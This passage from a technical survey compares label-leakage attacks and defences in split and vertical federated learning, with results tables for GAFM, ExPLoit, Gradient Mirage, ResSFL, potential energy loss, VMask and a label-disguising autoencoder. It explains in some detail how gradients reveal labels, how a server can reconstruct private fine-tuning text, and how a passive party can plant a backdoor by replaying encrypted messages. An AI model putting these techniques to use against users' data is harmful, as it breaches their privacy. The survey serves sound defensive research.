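With softened labels, the sign of a gradient no longer always gives the class. The second loss has the gradient $q-\tilde Y$. With $\Delta=0.2$, a positive sample has a target between 0.5 and 0.7, so if $q=0.6$ the gradient can be anywhere from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. But this only works once the model has learned something, because when $q$ is still 0.5 for every sample, all positive samples get negative gradients and all negative samples get positive ones, as with ordinary labels. Used alone, the softened loss leaked badly on most datasets, with leak AUCs of 0.7 or more on IMDB and ISIC.

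The generative loss is supposed to cancel this difference. Han and Guan observed on all four of their datasets that the generative loss's gradients separate the classes in the opposite direction. If the softened loss gives average gradients of $-0.2$ and $+0.2$ for the two classes and the generative loss gives $+0.15$ and $-0.15$, the averages of the combined gradients are 0.1 apart instead of 0.4.

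The GAFM paper's explanation for the opposite directions is heuristic, and nothing in the combined loss rewards cancellation. The discriminator takes labels and predictions as input but is not trained to infer labels from gradients. GAFM is therefore adversarial in the same sense as a generative adversarial network, but it does not simulate the attacker it is meant to stop.

### Privacy and accuracy side by side

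Han and Guan compared GAFM with Marvell and max_norm over ten runs per dataset, including Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Besides the norm attack, they used two attacks that assign each gradient to the class with the nearest centre. One uses the mean as the centre and the other uses the median. These two attacks assume the attacker knows both classes' centres, which in practice would require some labelled samples.

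Each cell below gives the average task AUC, followed by the highest average leak AUC among the three attacks.

| Data | Share positive | No defence | max_norm | Marvell | GAFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 39.9% | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.60 |
| Criteo | 22.7% | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.80 |
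| ISIC | 1.8% | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

GAFM looks best on the two datasets with fairly balanced classes, where it loses only one or two points of task AUC, compared with nine on ISIC. Its protection is weak on Criteo, where the training labels can be inferred from the gradients with an AUC of 0.80, higher than the joint model's test AUC of 0.67. Marvell's results varied more between runs than GAFM's, with task AUC on Spambase ranging from 0.59 to 0.82. The table reports only one Marvell result per dataset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy Marvell would regain with less noise. On Criteo, the combination of the two methods leaked less than either alone, with a slight loss of task performance.

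Han and Guan's figures for max_norm conflict with those of Li and colleagues. On ISIC, Han and Guan measured a leak AUC of 0.99 for the norm attack, the same as without a defence. But max_norm's formula equalises the average squared lengths of the gradients, and even a gradient of almost zero length would end up shorter than the longest one only about 68% of the time. An AUC near 1 therefore suggests that the two teams implemented or measured max_norm differently.

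GAFM may also leak labels through the embeddings, since its second loss trains $f(X)$ to predict the label directly. In the main experiments, one passive party supplied all the features, so that party could compute $q$ for every sample on its own. Ranking samples by $q$ should reveal a good deal about the labels, without gradients or auxiliary labels. The three attacks in the comparison use only gradients, so they would not measure this leakage.

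### Replaying the training

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists similarity comparisons and surrogate models among the main ways to infer labels from gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, use a surrogate model. During training, the passive party records each embedding $z_i$ and the gradient $\nabla_z L_i$ it receives for it. It then replays the training on its own, with a randomly initialised top model and a trainable label $y'_i$ for each sample. It adjusts both to minimise

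$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_zL_i-\nabla_zL'_i\|_2+\lambda_{ce}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[H(y'_i,p'_i)]}{H(P_y)}+\lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}(P_y\|P_{y'}).$$

The first term is small when the replayed gradients $\nabla_zL'_i$ match the recorded ones. The second favours definite labels that agree with the surrogate model's predictions $p'_i$. The third keeps the shares of the inferred classes, $P_{y'}$, close to the true shares, $P_y$, which the attacker is assumed to know. The attacker repeats the replay with up to 500 combinations of settings and keeps the one whose gradients match best. If the classes are equally common, the attacker also needs one labelled sample per class to match the inferred groups to classes.

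After ten passes of training, Kariyappa and Qureshi recovered over 99% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 94% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on Tiny-ImageNet. Their version of model completion, with four labelled samples per class, recovered 61% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100. The extra terms matter most when there are many classes. Without them, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 20%. A larger top model reduced the full attack's accuracy to 66%, although the attacker could try several surrogate architectures.

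The tested defence shortens long gradients and adds equal noise in every direction. On FashionMNIST, it reduced attack accuracy by 52% and test accuracy by only 2%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack accuracy by 79% but also reduced test accuracy by 38%.

This is evidence against equal noise, but it doesn't directly test Marvell. Marvell's bound covers any rule that scores a sample by its noisy gradient, but it doesn't cover a replay attacker, who also uses the sample's embedding and can collect gradients from many rounds.

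The results don't show whether GAFM would withstand a replay either. ExPLoit is designed to reproduce gradients from an ordinary loss with definite labels, but GAFM sends a mixture of gradients from two other losses, so the attack as published would use the wrong loss. An adaptive attacker could instead replay GAFM's own training with a surrogate generator and discriminator, but Han and Guan test only the norm, mean and median attacks.

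### Sorting gradients by direction

Liu and Lyu explain why their similarity-based attack works with more than two classes. Suppose an untrained model gives three classes equal probabilities. The error $p-y$ is $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ for a sample of class 1 and $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ for a sample of class 2. The errors of two samples have a cosine similarity of 1 if the samples share a class and $-0.5$ if they don't. Backpropagation through the top model distorts these angles, but usually not enough to mix the classes.

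The attack reached 99.9% accuracy on MNIST and 74.5% on CIFAR-10 even when the network was cut directly after the first layer, where the gradients have passed through nearly the whole network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped to 22.1%, still about twenty times better than guessing.

Liu and Lyu also report accurate predictions when the active party uses differential privacy or gradient compression. Neither defence is designed to hide the difference between two classes' gradients, so these results are weak evidence against Marvell. Marvell's bound covers scoring rules that sort a single round of gradients by class, provided that the normal distributions it assumes fit the real gradients. Label differential privacy, which trains on randomly altered labels, is a separate defence.

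For GAFM, the closest available test of a clustering attack is the mean attack, which also sorts gradients by class centre but has the advantage of being given the centres in advance. Its leak AUC was between 0.60 and 0.80, which suggests that a clustering attack would recover some labels, but far fewer than from undefended gradients.

The other half of the attack, which sorts embeddings after training, is more worrying for GAFM. With one labelled sample per class, it recovered 99.7% of the training labels and 85% of the test labels on a cancer detection task. Liu and Lyu tested it on ordinary split learning, but the attack doesn't use gradients, and neither Marvell nor GAFM disguises embeddings. Any protection would therefore have to come from a bottom model that separates the classes less well.

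### Gradient Mirage

In *Gradient Mirage*, Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026) address a similar attack on language models, but with the roles reversed, so that the server is the attacker. A client wants to fine-tune a model on private text and hires a server to do most of the computation. The client runs the first six and last five layers, and the server runs the rest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), so the labels are the private text itself.

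The server knows the public weights from which the fine-tuning started, and uses them as a stand-in for the client's last layers. It then searches for the token sequence that would produce the gradient it received. Without a defence, this recovers nearly all of the text. Gradient Mirage tries to ensure that no plausible sequence explains the gradient, by making three changes to it:

1. The client trains its last layers on all tokens but computes the gradient for the server from a changing subset. The subset mixes tokens that the model finds easy and hard to predict.
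2. It multiplies each token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000. When the gradient comes back to the client's first layers, the client divides it by the average, 1,750.
3. It turns the gradient in a random direction close to the original one, while keeping its length.

The table gives results for the stronger of two privacy settings. "Recovered" is the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the true text the attacker reproduces in the right order; a perfect score is 1. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. CodeAlpaca contains programming tasks, PIQA contains questions about everyday physics, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. In the last column, the client trains only its own last layers, so it would not have to send any gradient.

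| Model and data | Recovered, no defence | Recovered, defence | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, defence | Perplexity, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CodeAlpaca | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, PIQA | 0.99 | 0.21 | 7.40 | 7.40 | 8.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 1.00 | 0.11 | 10.59 | 10.64 | 12.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, CodeAlpaca | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
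| Llama-2-7B, PIQA | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5.29 | 5.63 | 6.27 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.03 | 9.71 | 10.43 | 11.20 |
| DeepSeek-7B, CodeAlpaca | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| DeepSeek-7B, PIQA | 1.00 | 0.07 | 5.79 | 6.67 | 7.44 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.03 | 10.01 | 11.99 | 13.72 |

Under the same attack, the best competing defence still let the server recover text with scores between 0.31 and 0.89. Gradient Mirage barely reduces Llama-3's performance, but it reduces DeepSeek's much more. With CodeAlpaca, training the whole model improves DeepSeek's perplexity by 1.06 over training the last layers alone, and the defence preserves only 0.14 of that gain.

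The random multiplication provides much of the protection. On Llama-3 with CodeAlpaca and the weaker privacy setting, the attacker's score was 0.35 with it and 0.71 without it. Miao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that tries to learn a common scale factor while it reconstructs the text, and found that this hardly helped.

That attacker was probably too weak. If it had learned the factor correctly, the average multiplier should barely have mattered, yet its score fell from 0.36 to 0.18 when the average rose from 100 to 4,000. An attacker who knows the defence could divide the gradient by 1,750, leaving each token's weight within about 14% of its normal value. The score of 0.71 without multiplication gives a rough idea of what such an attacker might achieve.

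Randomly turning the gradients gives a formal privacy guarantee, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at these settings. For two gradients at right angles, the stronger setting allows the probability of the same output to differ by a factor of about $e^{804}$. As with GAFM, the evidence for the defence therefore comes only from tests against the attacks tried so far.

Gradient Mirage would also need changes before an active party could use it against a passive party in vertical learning. Its client can undo the multiplication because it runs the first layers itself, but in vertical learning the attacker runs the bottom model. A classification task has only one label per sample, so omitting that label would leave no gradient to send for the sample.

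## Training the bottom model against a simulated inference attacker

Marvell and GAFM disguise gradients, but the model completion attack uses the trained bottom model. To stop it, the active party has to change what the bottom model learns, for example by training it against a simulated attacker, or deny the passive party a usable copy. Such training already works for protecting other private data, namely the images that clients feed into a shared network.

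### Hiding images: ResSFL

Li and colleagues (a different team from Marvell's) presented ResSFL at CVPR 2022. They study a variant of split learning in which many clients run the first layers of a network on their own pictures and a server runs the rest. The server is the attacker. It trains an inversion model, a network that reconstructs the clients' pictures from the embeddings they send.

The defence puts an inversion model $D$ into the training loop. With $C$ for the client's layers and $S$ for the server's, the problem is

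$$\min_{C,S}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_i\Big[L\big(S(C(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,R\big(D(C(x_i)),x_i\big)\Big].$$

$R$ is a similarity score that rises as the reconstruction looks more like the original picture. For each batch, the client first adjusts $D$ to raise $R$. It then holds $D$ fixed while it and the server reduce the classification loss, and the client also trains its own layers to lower $R$.

The simulated attacker has to be strong. A weak inversion model reconstructed images poorly from the start, so its score was already low and training could reduce it only a little. But a strong one takes 76 million operations per image, over three times as many as the client's own layers. Resistance to inversion also builds up slowly, so the images are exposed in the early rounds.

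ResSFL addresses both problems with a transfer step. An expert, either a powerful client or an outside party, first trains the network on another dataset against a strong inversion model. The expert also adds bottleneck layers, which reduce the number of channels in the embedding. The clients start from the expert's layers and continue training at a low learning rate against the weakest inversion model, which they update only once every five steps. This requires about 27% more computation from a client than undefended training.

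The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with two clients and an expert trained on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pictures, so a higher error means better privacy. Li and colleagues aimed for an error of at least 0.02. For the competing defences, the table shows the strongest setting they tried.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Error, weakest inversion model | Error, best inversion model |
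|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | – | 0.005 |
| Random noise on embeddings | 58.4 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Adversarial noise on embeddings | 62.0 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Distance correlation | 62.1 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Bottleneck layers alone | 58.0 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| ResSFL | 67.5 | 0.072 | 0.050 |

ResSFL raises the error tenfold and lowers accuracy by one point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error per pixel rises from about 7% to 22% of the range. The true drop in accuracy may be a little larger, because the undefended network apparently didn't get the extra training on CIFAR-10. The table also shows that a weak test can be misleading. Distance correlation, which adds a loss term to make embeddings statistically less dependent on the pictures, does very well against the weakest inversion model but misses the target against the best one.

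The simulated attacker still matters after the transfer. When the clients fine-tuned the expert's layers without it, accuracy was 67.9% but the error fell to 0.022. Freezing the layers gave an accuracy of only 62.4% and an error of 0.077.

The accuracy loss isn't small for every network. A ResNet-20 lost almost six points in one configuration, while a MobileNet lost half a point. The transfer can also fail completely. When the expert was trained on CIFAR-100 and the clients worked on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.005, no better than the undefended figure in the table. Li and colleagues' explanation is that CIFAR-10 is harder to protect, so resistance learned on CIFAR-100 doesn't carry over.

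ResSFL can succeed because a classifier needs only part of the information in a picture. Training can remove a cat's exact colours and outlines from the embedding while keeping enough to recognise it as a cat.

### The same game with labels

To hide labels, the active party would replace the inversion model with an attacker $h$ that predicts the label from the embedding. With $G$ for the bottom model and $F$ for the top model, the objective is the task loss minus a weight times the attacker's loss, averaged over the training samples:

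$$\min_{G,F}\ \max_{h}\ \Big(L\big(F(G(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(h(G(x)),y\big)\Big)$$

The attacker $h$ maximises the expression by making its own loss small. The bottom model has to make that loss large while keeping the task loss small.

The active party can run this game without access to the bottom model's parameters. In each round it trains $h$ on the embeddings and the true labels, updates the top model, and sends back the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the embeddings. An honest-but-curious passive party applies this gradient as it would any other.

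The trouble is that $F$ and $h$ do the same job. Suppose the passive party supplies all the features, the two networks have the same form, and both train on all the labels until they can't improve. For any given bottom model they then reach the same loss, $\ell^*(G)$, and the problem shrinks to

$$\min_G\ (1-\lambda)\,\ell^*(G).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best bottom model is the one ordinary training would find, so the game adds no protection. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best bottom model is the one with the highest loss, so its embedding carries no information about the label.

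Suppose that, with two equally common classes, a good embedding has a loss of 0.1 and a useless one has a loss of 0.69. With $\lambda=0.5$, the objective is 0.05 for the good embedding and 0.35 for the useless one, so the good one has the lower value. With $\lambda=2$, the values are $-0.10$ and $-0.69$, so the useless one has the lower value. No weight trades a little accuracy for a little privacy. In real training, the change from good to useless embeddings would be less abrupt as $\lambda$ increases, because the networks differ and $h$ never finishes learning. But any protection gained that way depends on $h$ being weaker than the real attacker.

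Methods without a simulated attacker face the same conflict. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of distance correlation that makes embeddings less dependent on the labels. On AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics, it cut the accuracy of model completion from 51.6% to 25.0%, the level of random guessing, but it also cut the joint model's accuracy from 92.6% to 25.3%.

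### Where the conflict eases

The argument changes if the active party also has useful features, because the top model then receives both parties' embeddings and the attacker sees only one. In the extreme case, each party holds one random bit per sample, and the label is 1 when the two bits differ. The passive party's bit alone gives no information about the label, so its bottom model could pass the bit on unchanged and the attacker could still only guess. The top model would have both bits and could predict every label correctly.

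Real data is rarely that convenient, but spreading the features over more parties can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues divided the pixels of handwritten digits among two to ten parties and applied no defence. With two parties, model completion recovered 80.7% of the labels, compared with 41.4% for an attacker who started from an untrained bottom model. With ten parties the figures were 19.8% and 20.5%, so the attacker gained nothing from the joint training, while the joint model's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.7%. Splitting the features was less effective for photographs. When CIFAR-10 was divided among four parties, each passive party still recovered 53 to 57% of the labels, compared with 15 to 17% from an untrained bottom model.

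An active party with good features can also do without some of what the passive party contributes. On CIFAR-10, the active party's half of each photograph gave 87.6% accuracy alone and 92.1% with the other half. Distance correlation reduced accuracy by only one point, but it gave little protection, since the attacker still recovered 58.0% of the labels, down from 72.9%. An active party that needs little from the embedding also has less reason to train jointly.

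The shrunken formula also assumes that $h$ learns from every label in the training set, as the top model does, but a real attacker may have only a few per class. An embedding that is easy to learn from with 50,000 labels could therefore be hard to learn from with 40.

### Potential energy loss

*Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) uses this difference. Ordinary training gathers the embeddings of each class into a tight cluster far from the other clusters, which is why model completion needs so few labels. The paper's method spreads each class's embeddings out towards the decision boundary, beyond which the top model would predict another class.

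The idea comes from electrostatics. Charges of the same sign repel each other and collect on the surface of a conductor. Zheng and colleagues treat embeddings of the same class as like charges and add their potential energy to the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{pe}}=\sum_{c}\ \sum_{\substack{z,z'\in Z_c\\ z\neq z'}}\frac{1}{\theta(z,z')},\qquad L'=L+\alpha L_{\mathrm{pe}}.$$

$Z_c$ contains the embeddings of class $c$ in the batch, $\theta(z,z')$ is the angle between two of them in radians, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repulsion. A pair 0.1 radians apart adds 10 to the sum, while a pair at right angles adds 0.64. The method also scales all embeddings to the same length, because otherwise the repulsion could push them outwards and leave the classes as far apart as before.

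The first version of the paper, *Making Split Learning Resilient to Label Leakage by Potential Energy Loss* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives two reasons why scattering hurts an attacker with few labels. A small sample from a scattered class gives a poor estimate of the class's centre. When many embeddings lie near the decision boundary, a small error in the boundary's position also misclassifies many of them.

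Two classes on a circle, each occupying one half, illustrate the second effect. The correct boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the attacker's line is tilted by 15 degrees. If each class is bunched in the middle of its half, the attacker makes no mistakes. If half of each class lies within 15 degrees of the boundary, evenly divided between the two ends, the same tilt misclassifies a quarter of the samples. This affects the top model much less because it trains on all the labels and can place the line accurately.

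As with Marvell, the training uses a formula in place of a simulated attacker. The active party can compute this formula from the embeddings and labels it already has.

Zheng and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries. The attacker knew between 1 and 32 labels per class and trained a new top model on the embeddings. They call it "perfect protection" when this attacker does no better than one who trains a whole network from scratch on the same few labels. This standard is generous, because training from scratch on so little data works badly.

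The attack grew stronger under every defence as the attacker knew more labels, and stronger protection usually lowered the joint model's accuracy. At equal test accuracy, potential energy loss reduced the attacker's accuracy significantly more than distance correlation or random label flipping did. It often achieved perfect protection, which the other two rarely did. When the network was cut at an earlier layer, it could achieve perfect protection even if the attacker knew 32 labels per class.

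The size of the embedding changes how many labels the attacker needs. In a test on the digits 0 and 1, the attacker reached nearly 100% accuracy with 10 labels per class when embeddings had 4 numbers. With embeddings of 128 numbers, its accuracy stayed below 90% even with 40 labels per class. A simple classifier trained on the images themselves would probably do better, because 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart. With five labels or fewer, the larger embeddings were slightly worse for privacy, and Zheng and colleagues have no explanation for this.

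The loss also protects against attackers without labels. On all four datasets, clustering the embeddings matched the classes less well than clustering the raw inputs did. On MNIST, two embeddings trained with the loss are about at right angles whether or not they share a class, so comparing pairs reveals little, which may explain the result. Under distance correlation, many pairs from the same class still point in almost the same direction.

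An attacker who holds the bottom model can also use the outputs of its earlier layers, where the repulsion doesn't act directly. Zheng and colleagues tested this attack and found that it worked better than attacking the last layer, but still recovered far fewer labels than from an undefended model.

The attacker in these tests trains only on labelled samples, so it lacks an important resource, the tens of thousands of unlabelled samples that Fu and colleagues' model completion also trains on. Zheng and colleagues set semi-supervised methods aside because they can work without a trained bottom model, but that doesn't show how well they work with one.

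Zheng and colleagues prove that minimising the potential energy puts some of the embeddings near the border of a region, but they don't show how many. They acknowledge that they have no bound on the leakage.

They also leave it to other defences to stop labels leaking through the gradients during training. This matters because the protection depends on the attacker having few labels, and a passive party that reads labels from the gradients would have thousands. The repulsion may also add a new leak. It pushes each embedding away from others of the same class, and the passive party knows every embedding it sent in the batch, so it could look for the grouping that best explains the gradients.

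### VMask: a simulated attacker as a gauge

VMask keeps useful information in the embedding and denies the passive party a complete bottom model. It runs a simulated attacker during training, but uses it only to measure leakage and doesn't train the bottom model against it. Going by Tan and colleagues' descriptions, none of the twelve defences in their comparison trains against a simulated label attacker either.

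The masking uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a number into random-looking parts held by different parties. A weight of 0.7 might become 5.2 for the passive party and $-4.5$ for the active party. For an input of 2, the parts give 10.4 and $-9.0$, which add up to the correct 1.4. The actual protocol also splits the input so the active party doesn't learn it. Linear layers consist of additions and multiplications, which secret sharing reproduces exactly, so masking them should barely affect the joint model. But when training ends, the passive party has only random-looking numbers for the masked layers.

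Masking everything is slow, so VMask chooses the layers again after each pass through the data:

1. The active party trains a shadow model, which has the same architecture as the passive party's bottom model, on a small auxiliary dataset. The current top model stays fixed.
2. It runs model completion on the shadow model and compares the attack accuracy with a limit it has set, the privacy budget.
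3. If the attack exceeds the limit, it replaces one layer of the shadow model with random numbers and runs the attack again. It starts with the layers that have had the largest gradients so far and continues until the attack falls below the limit or no layers are left.
4. The parties mask the same layers of the real bottom model for the next pass.

The choice of which layers to mask greatly affects the attack's success. In a small network trained on MNIST, masking only the first layer reduced attack success to 54.8%, while masking only the fifth left it at 83.7%. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, attack success was 27.7% with the first and third layers masked, compared with 50.4% with the first and second masked.

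The next table covers five types of network. The first three result columns are averages over three datasets each, in percentage points. "Excess" is how much more accurate the attack is than one that starts from an untrained bottom model. Training time is the time to reach a set accuracy on one dataset, as a multiple of the time ordinary vertical training takes.

| Bottom model | Change in joint accuracy | Excess, no defence | Excess, VMask | Training time |
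|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP3 (simple network) | −0.06 | 20.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 times |
| LeNet5 (small image network) | −0.19 | 36.6 | −0.5 | 5.9 times |
| VGG13 (image network) | −0.08 | 46.0 | 0.8 | 19 times |
| ResNet18 (image network) | −0.34 | 44.4 | 3.4 | 21 times |
| DistilBERT (text Transformer) | −0.09 | 28.5 | 8.1 | 1.8 times |

Tan and colleagues report that VMask reduces attack accuracy to "a random guessing level" while lowering the Transformer's accuracy by only 0.09% on average. The 0.09% figure is right, but the attack claim needs two qualifications. Their random level is the accuracy of an attacker with an untrained bottom model, which is a sensible baseline, but on one ten-class task that attacker recovers 41% of the labels, where guessing would recover 10%. VMask also gives the least protection to DistilBERT, the model behind the 0.09% figure, where the attack stays eight points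 above the baseline.

DistilBERT also has the best running time, partly because VMask could choose only from the first two of its six attention blocks. A variant that masks all layers in every pass brought the attack down to the baseline, but it lowered accuracy by half a point and took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary training. The slowdown is much greater for the larger image networks. Training the ResNet18 took over three hours instead of about nine minutes. Methods that rely on encryption are far slower still, and VMask was up to 60,846 times faster than one of them.

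The budget is a target that the real attack can exceed. The budget was 25% in all the tests in the table, but the attack reached 38.2% on AG's News, where it reached 28.7% even against an untrained bottom model. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, the attack stayed under every budget that Tan and colleagues set.

The method assumes that the passive parties follow the protocol and don't collude, and that the active party knows the architecture of their bottom models. It also needs auxiliary samples with the same kind of features as the passive party's, equal in number to 1 to 5% of the passive party's samples. Tan and colleagues suggest buying such data or using samples that the parties couldn't match. The auxiliary samples needn't closely resemble the passive party's. With pictures of clothing as auxiliary data, VMask held the attack on MNIST to 43.4%, about six points above the baseline. Their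 other example of data from "a completely different task" is less convincing, because it pairs CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, which is an extension of CIFAR-10.

A more serious doubt is that the passive party sees each masked layer's inputs and outputs, so it can try to solve for the weights. Tan and colleagues argue that it can't do this for a fully connected layer if each batch has fewer samples than the layer has inputs, since the weights change after every batch. But the weights stop changing after training, and the passive party could then collect as many samples as it needs while the model is in use.

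Convolutional layers, the main component of image networks, are easier to solve because they apply the same few weights across the image. By Tan and colleagues' own condition, a layer is safe only if its kernel, the small window of weights, is wider than $(h+2p+s)/(s+1)$, for an input $h$ pixels wide with padding $p$ and stride $s$. With $h=16$ and $p=s=1$, the kernel must be wider than 9.5 pixels, but VGG13's kernels are 3 pixels wide.

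The passive party may not need the weights. It could save the embeddings from the last pass through the training data and train a classifier on them, much as the attacker does in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The classifier would give it labels for the training samples, but not for new people. The VMask experiments don't test this, because their attacks all start from the masked bottom model. Tan and colleagues point out that VMask leaves embeddings and gradients unchanged, and they recommend combining it with defences such as Marvell and distance correlation. Defending the embeddings brings back the conflict with the task.

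## Training on disguised labels, and the attack that replaces labels

An active party can also disguise the labels instead of changing the network. It trains the joint model on the disguised labels and translates the predictions back, so a passive party that infers labels should get only the disguised ones. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks that work even when the parties encrypt their messages, and proposes such a defence. A passive party can use one attack to recover the labels and the other to make the joint model learn a label of its choosing, so even a party with no labels to flip can poison vertical learning.

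### Reading labels from an average

Homomorphic encryption lets a party do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without reading them. In the system that Liu and colleagues attack, the passive party sends encrypted class scores and receives encrypted gradients. From these it computes the encrypted gradient of its bottom model, averaged over the batch. It adds a random mask and sends the result to a trusted third party, which decrypts it without learning the gradient. The passive party then removes the mask and can read only the batch average, which practitioners commonly assume is safe to share.

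The average can still reveal every label in a small batch. Suppose the batch has two patients, and the last layer of the bottom model has two inputs, with values (1, 2) for patient A and (1, 3) for patient B. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the gradients at the output for "ill". The passive party knows the inputs and can read the average gradients of the two weights leading to that output:

$$\frac{u_A+u_B}{2}=0.1,\qquad \frac{2u_A+3u_B}{2}=0.5.$$

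The solution is $u_A=-0.4$ and $u_B=0.6$. The system has no trainable top model, so a negative value marks the true class, as in the direct attack. Patient A is therefore ill and patient B is not. The same calculation recovers every label if the batch has no more samples than the last layer has inputs and no sample's inputs are a linear combination of the others'.

Larger batches give more unknowns than equations, but the attacker only needs to know which entry is negative for each sample. In Liu and colleagues' gradient inversion attack, the attacker guesses a label and the other party's scores for every sample, computes the average gradient these guesses would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. The attack needs no auxiliary labels. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100, it recovered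 99.9% and 92.2%, respectively.

Encryption therefore protects labels poorly in this kind of system. A trainable top model would help more. He, Niu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LabObf* that gradient inversion stops working if the active party adds layers before the final conversion to probabilities.

### Replacing a label without reading it

The replacement attack plants a backdoor, which makes the joint model output a label chosen by the attacker, the target label, whenever an input contains the trigger. The attacker needs at least one sample it knows has the target label, and Liu and colleagues used ten. During training, the attacker passes off its trigger samples as these known samples, so its bottom model learns to associate the trigger with the target label. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt anything, because it only reuses encrypted messages in the wrong place.

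In the experiments, at most about 1% of samples contained the trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of trigger inputs in some settings, while accuracy on the main task stayed high. If the attack was too strong, the main task failed as well, which the active party would notice. If the attack was moderate, an active party that checks only ordinary test accuracy would probably miss the backdoor.

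### An autoencoder for labels

Liu and colleagues' defence is a confusional autoencoder, a pair of small networks that the active party trains before joint training begins. The encoder turns a true label $y$ into a soft label $\tilde y$, a list of probabilities, and the decoder turns $\tilde y$ back into an estimate $\hat y$ of the true label. Together they minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Entropy}(\tilde y),$$

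where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when the decoder recovers the true label. The second pushes the soft label away from the true one, and the third spreads its probability over several classes. The training data are randomly generated labels, so this step requires no features and no help from the passive party.

Take a task with the classes "ill" and "healthy", and suppose the encoder turns "ill" into $(0.4,\,0.6)$ and "healthy" into $(0.6,\,0.4)$. At the start of training, the joint model gives every patient the probabilities $(0.5,\,0.5)$. With true labels, an ill patient's gradient would be $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. With the soft label it is

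$$(0.5,\,0.5)-(0.4,\,0.6)=(0.1,\,-0.1),$$

so the direct attack wrongly gives "healthy". After training, the joint model might output $(0.43,\,0.57)$ for a new patient, which the decoder translates to "ill".

Despite the disguise, the attacker can still sort the patients into two groups, because a healthy patient's gradient is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, the reverse of an ill patient's. It then needs only one auxiliary label to identify which group is ill. Stronger confusion can't remove the difference between the gradients, because the decoder needs it.

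### What survives the disguise

With ten classes, the encoder can spread each label over several wrong ones, but it still gives every cat the same soft label and every dog a different one. Their gradients therefore differ at the start of training, and the similarity-based attack of Liu and Lyu needs only that difference. The bottom model also still learns to separate cats from dogs. Liu and colleagues found that gradient inversion on the encoded labels gave samples of one class several different labels, and concluded that the passive party could no longer group its samples. That conclusion applies only to attacks that output a single label per sample.

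The CIFAR-10 experiments support this. Each cell gives attack accuracy, then joint-model accuracy, both in per cent. Discrete SGD is the gradient rounding that Fu and colleagues tested. The model completion attacks use 40 auxiliary labels.

| Attack | No defence | Autoencoder | Discrete SGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 / 83.1 | 0.1 / 81.8 | 94.0 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 81.0 |
| Gradient inversion, batches of 2,048 | 89.3 / 81.5 | 26.3 / 80.6 | 89.0 / 71.1 | 6.0 / 74.3 |
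| Passive model completion | 69.8 / 81.1 | 66.1 / 80.1 | 25.2 / 67.1 | 31.7 / 79.3 |
| Active model completion | 74.1 / 80.8 | 72.2 / 80.1 | 23.1 / 66.0 | 64.0 / 77.5 |

The autoencoder stops attacks that read a label directly from gradients and lowers accuracy by only about one point. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it barely affects model completion, because an attacker with true labels can learn how the disguised labels relate to them. Adding discrete SGD more than halves the passive attack's success but leaves the active attack's success at 64.0%.

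An attack accuracy of nearly zero still reveals information about the labels. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can rule out the predicted class for almost every sample. In a two-class task, the attacker could reverse its answers and be right almost every time.

The autoencoder also defends against the replacement attack, but only with the entropy term. Without that term, it mostly swaps one class label for another, including for the samples that the attacker imitates, so the backdoor still works. When the entropy term added enough confusion, the autoencoder suppressed the backdoor about as well as gradient noise did and preserved much more accuracy. This also held on a 20-class subset of CIFAR-100 when three passive parties attacked together, each with its own part of the trigger.

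### SecDT: more classes than the task has

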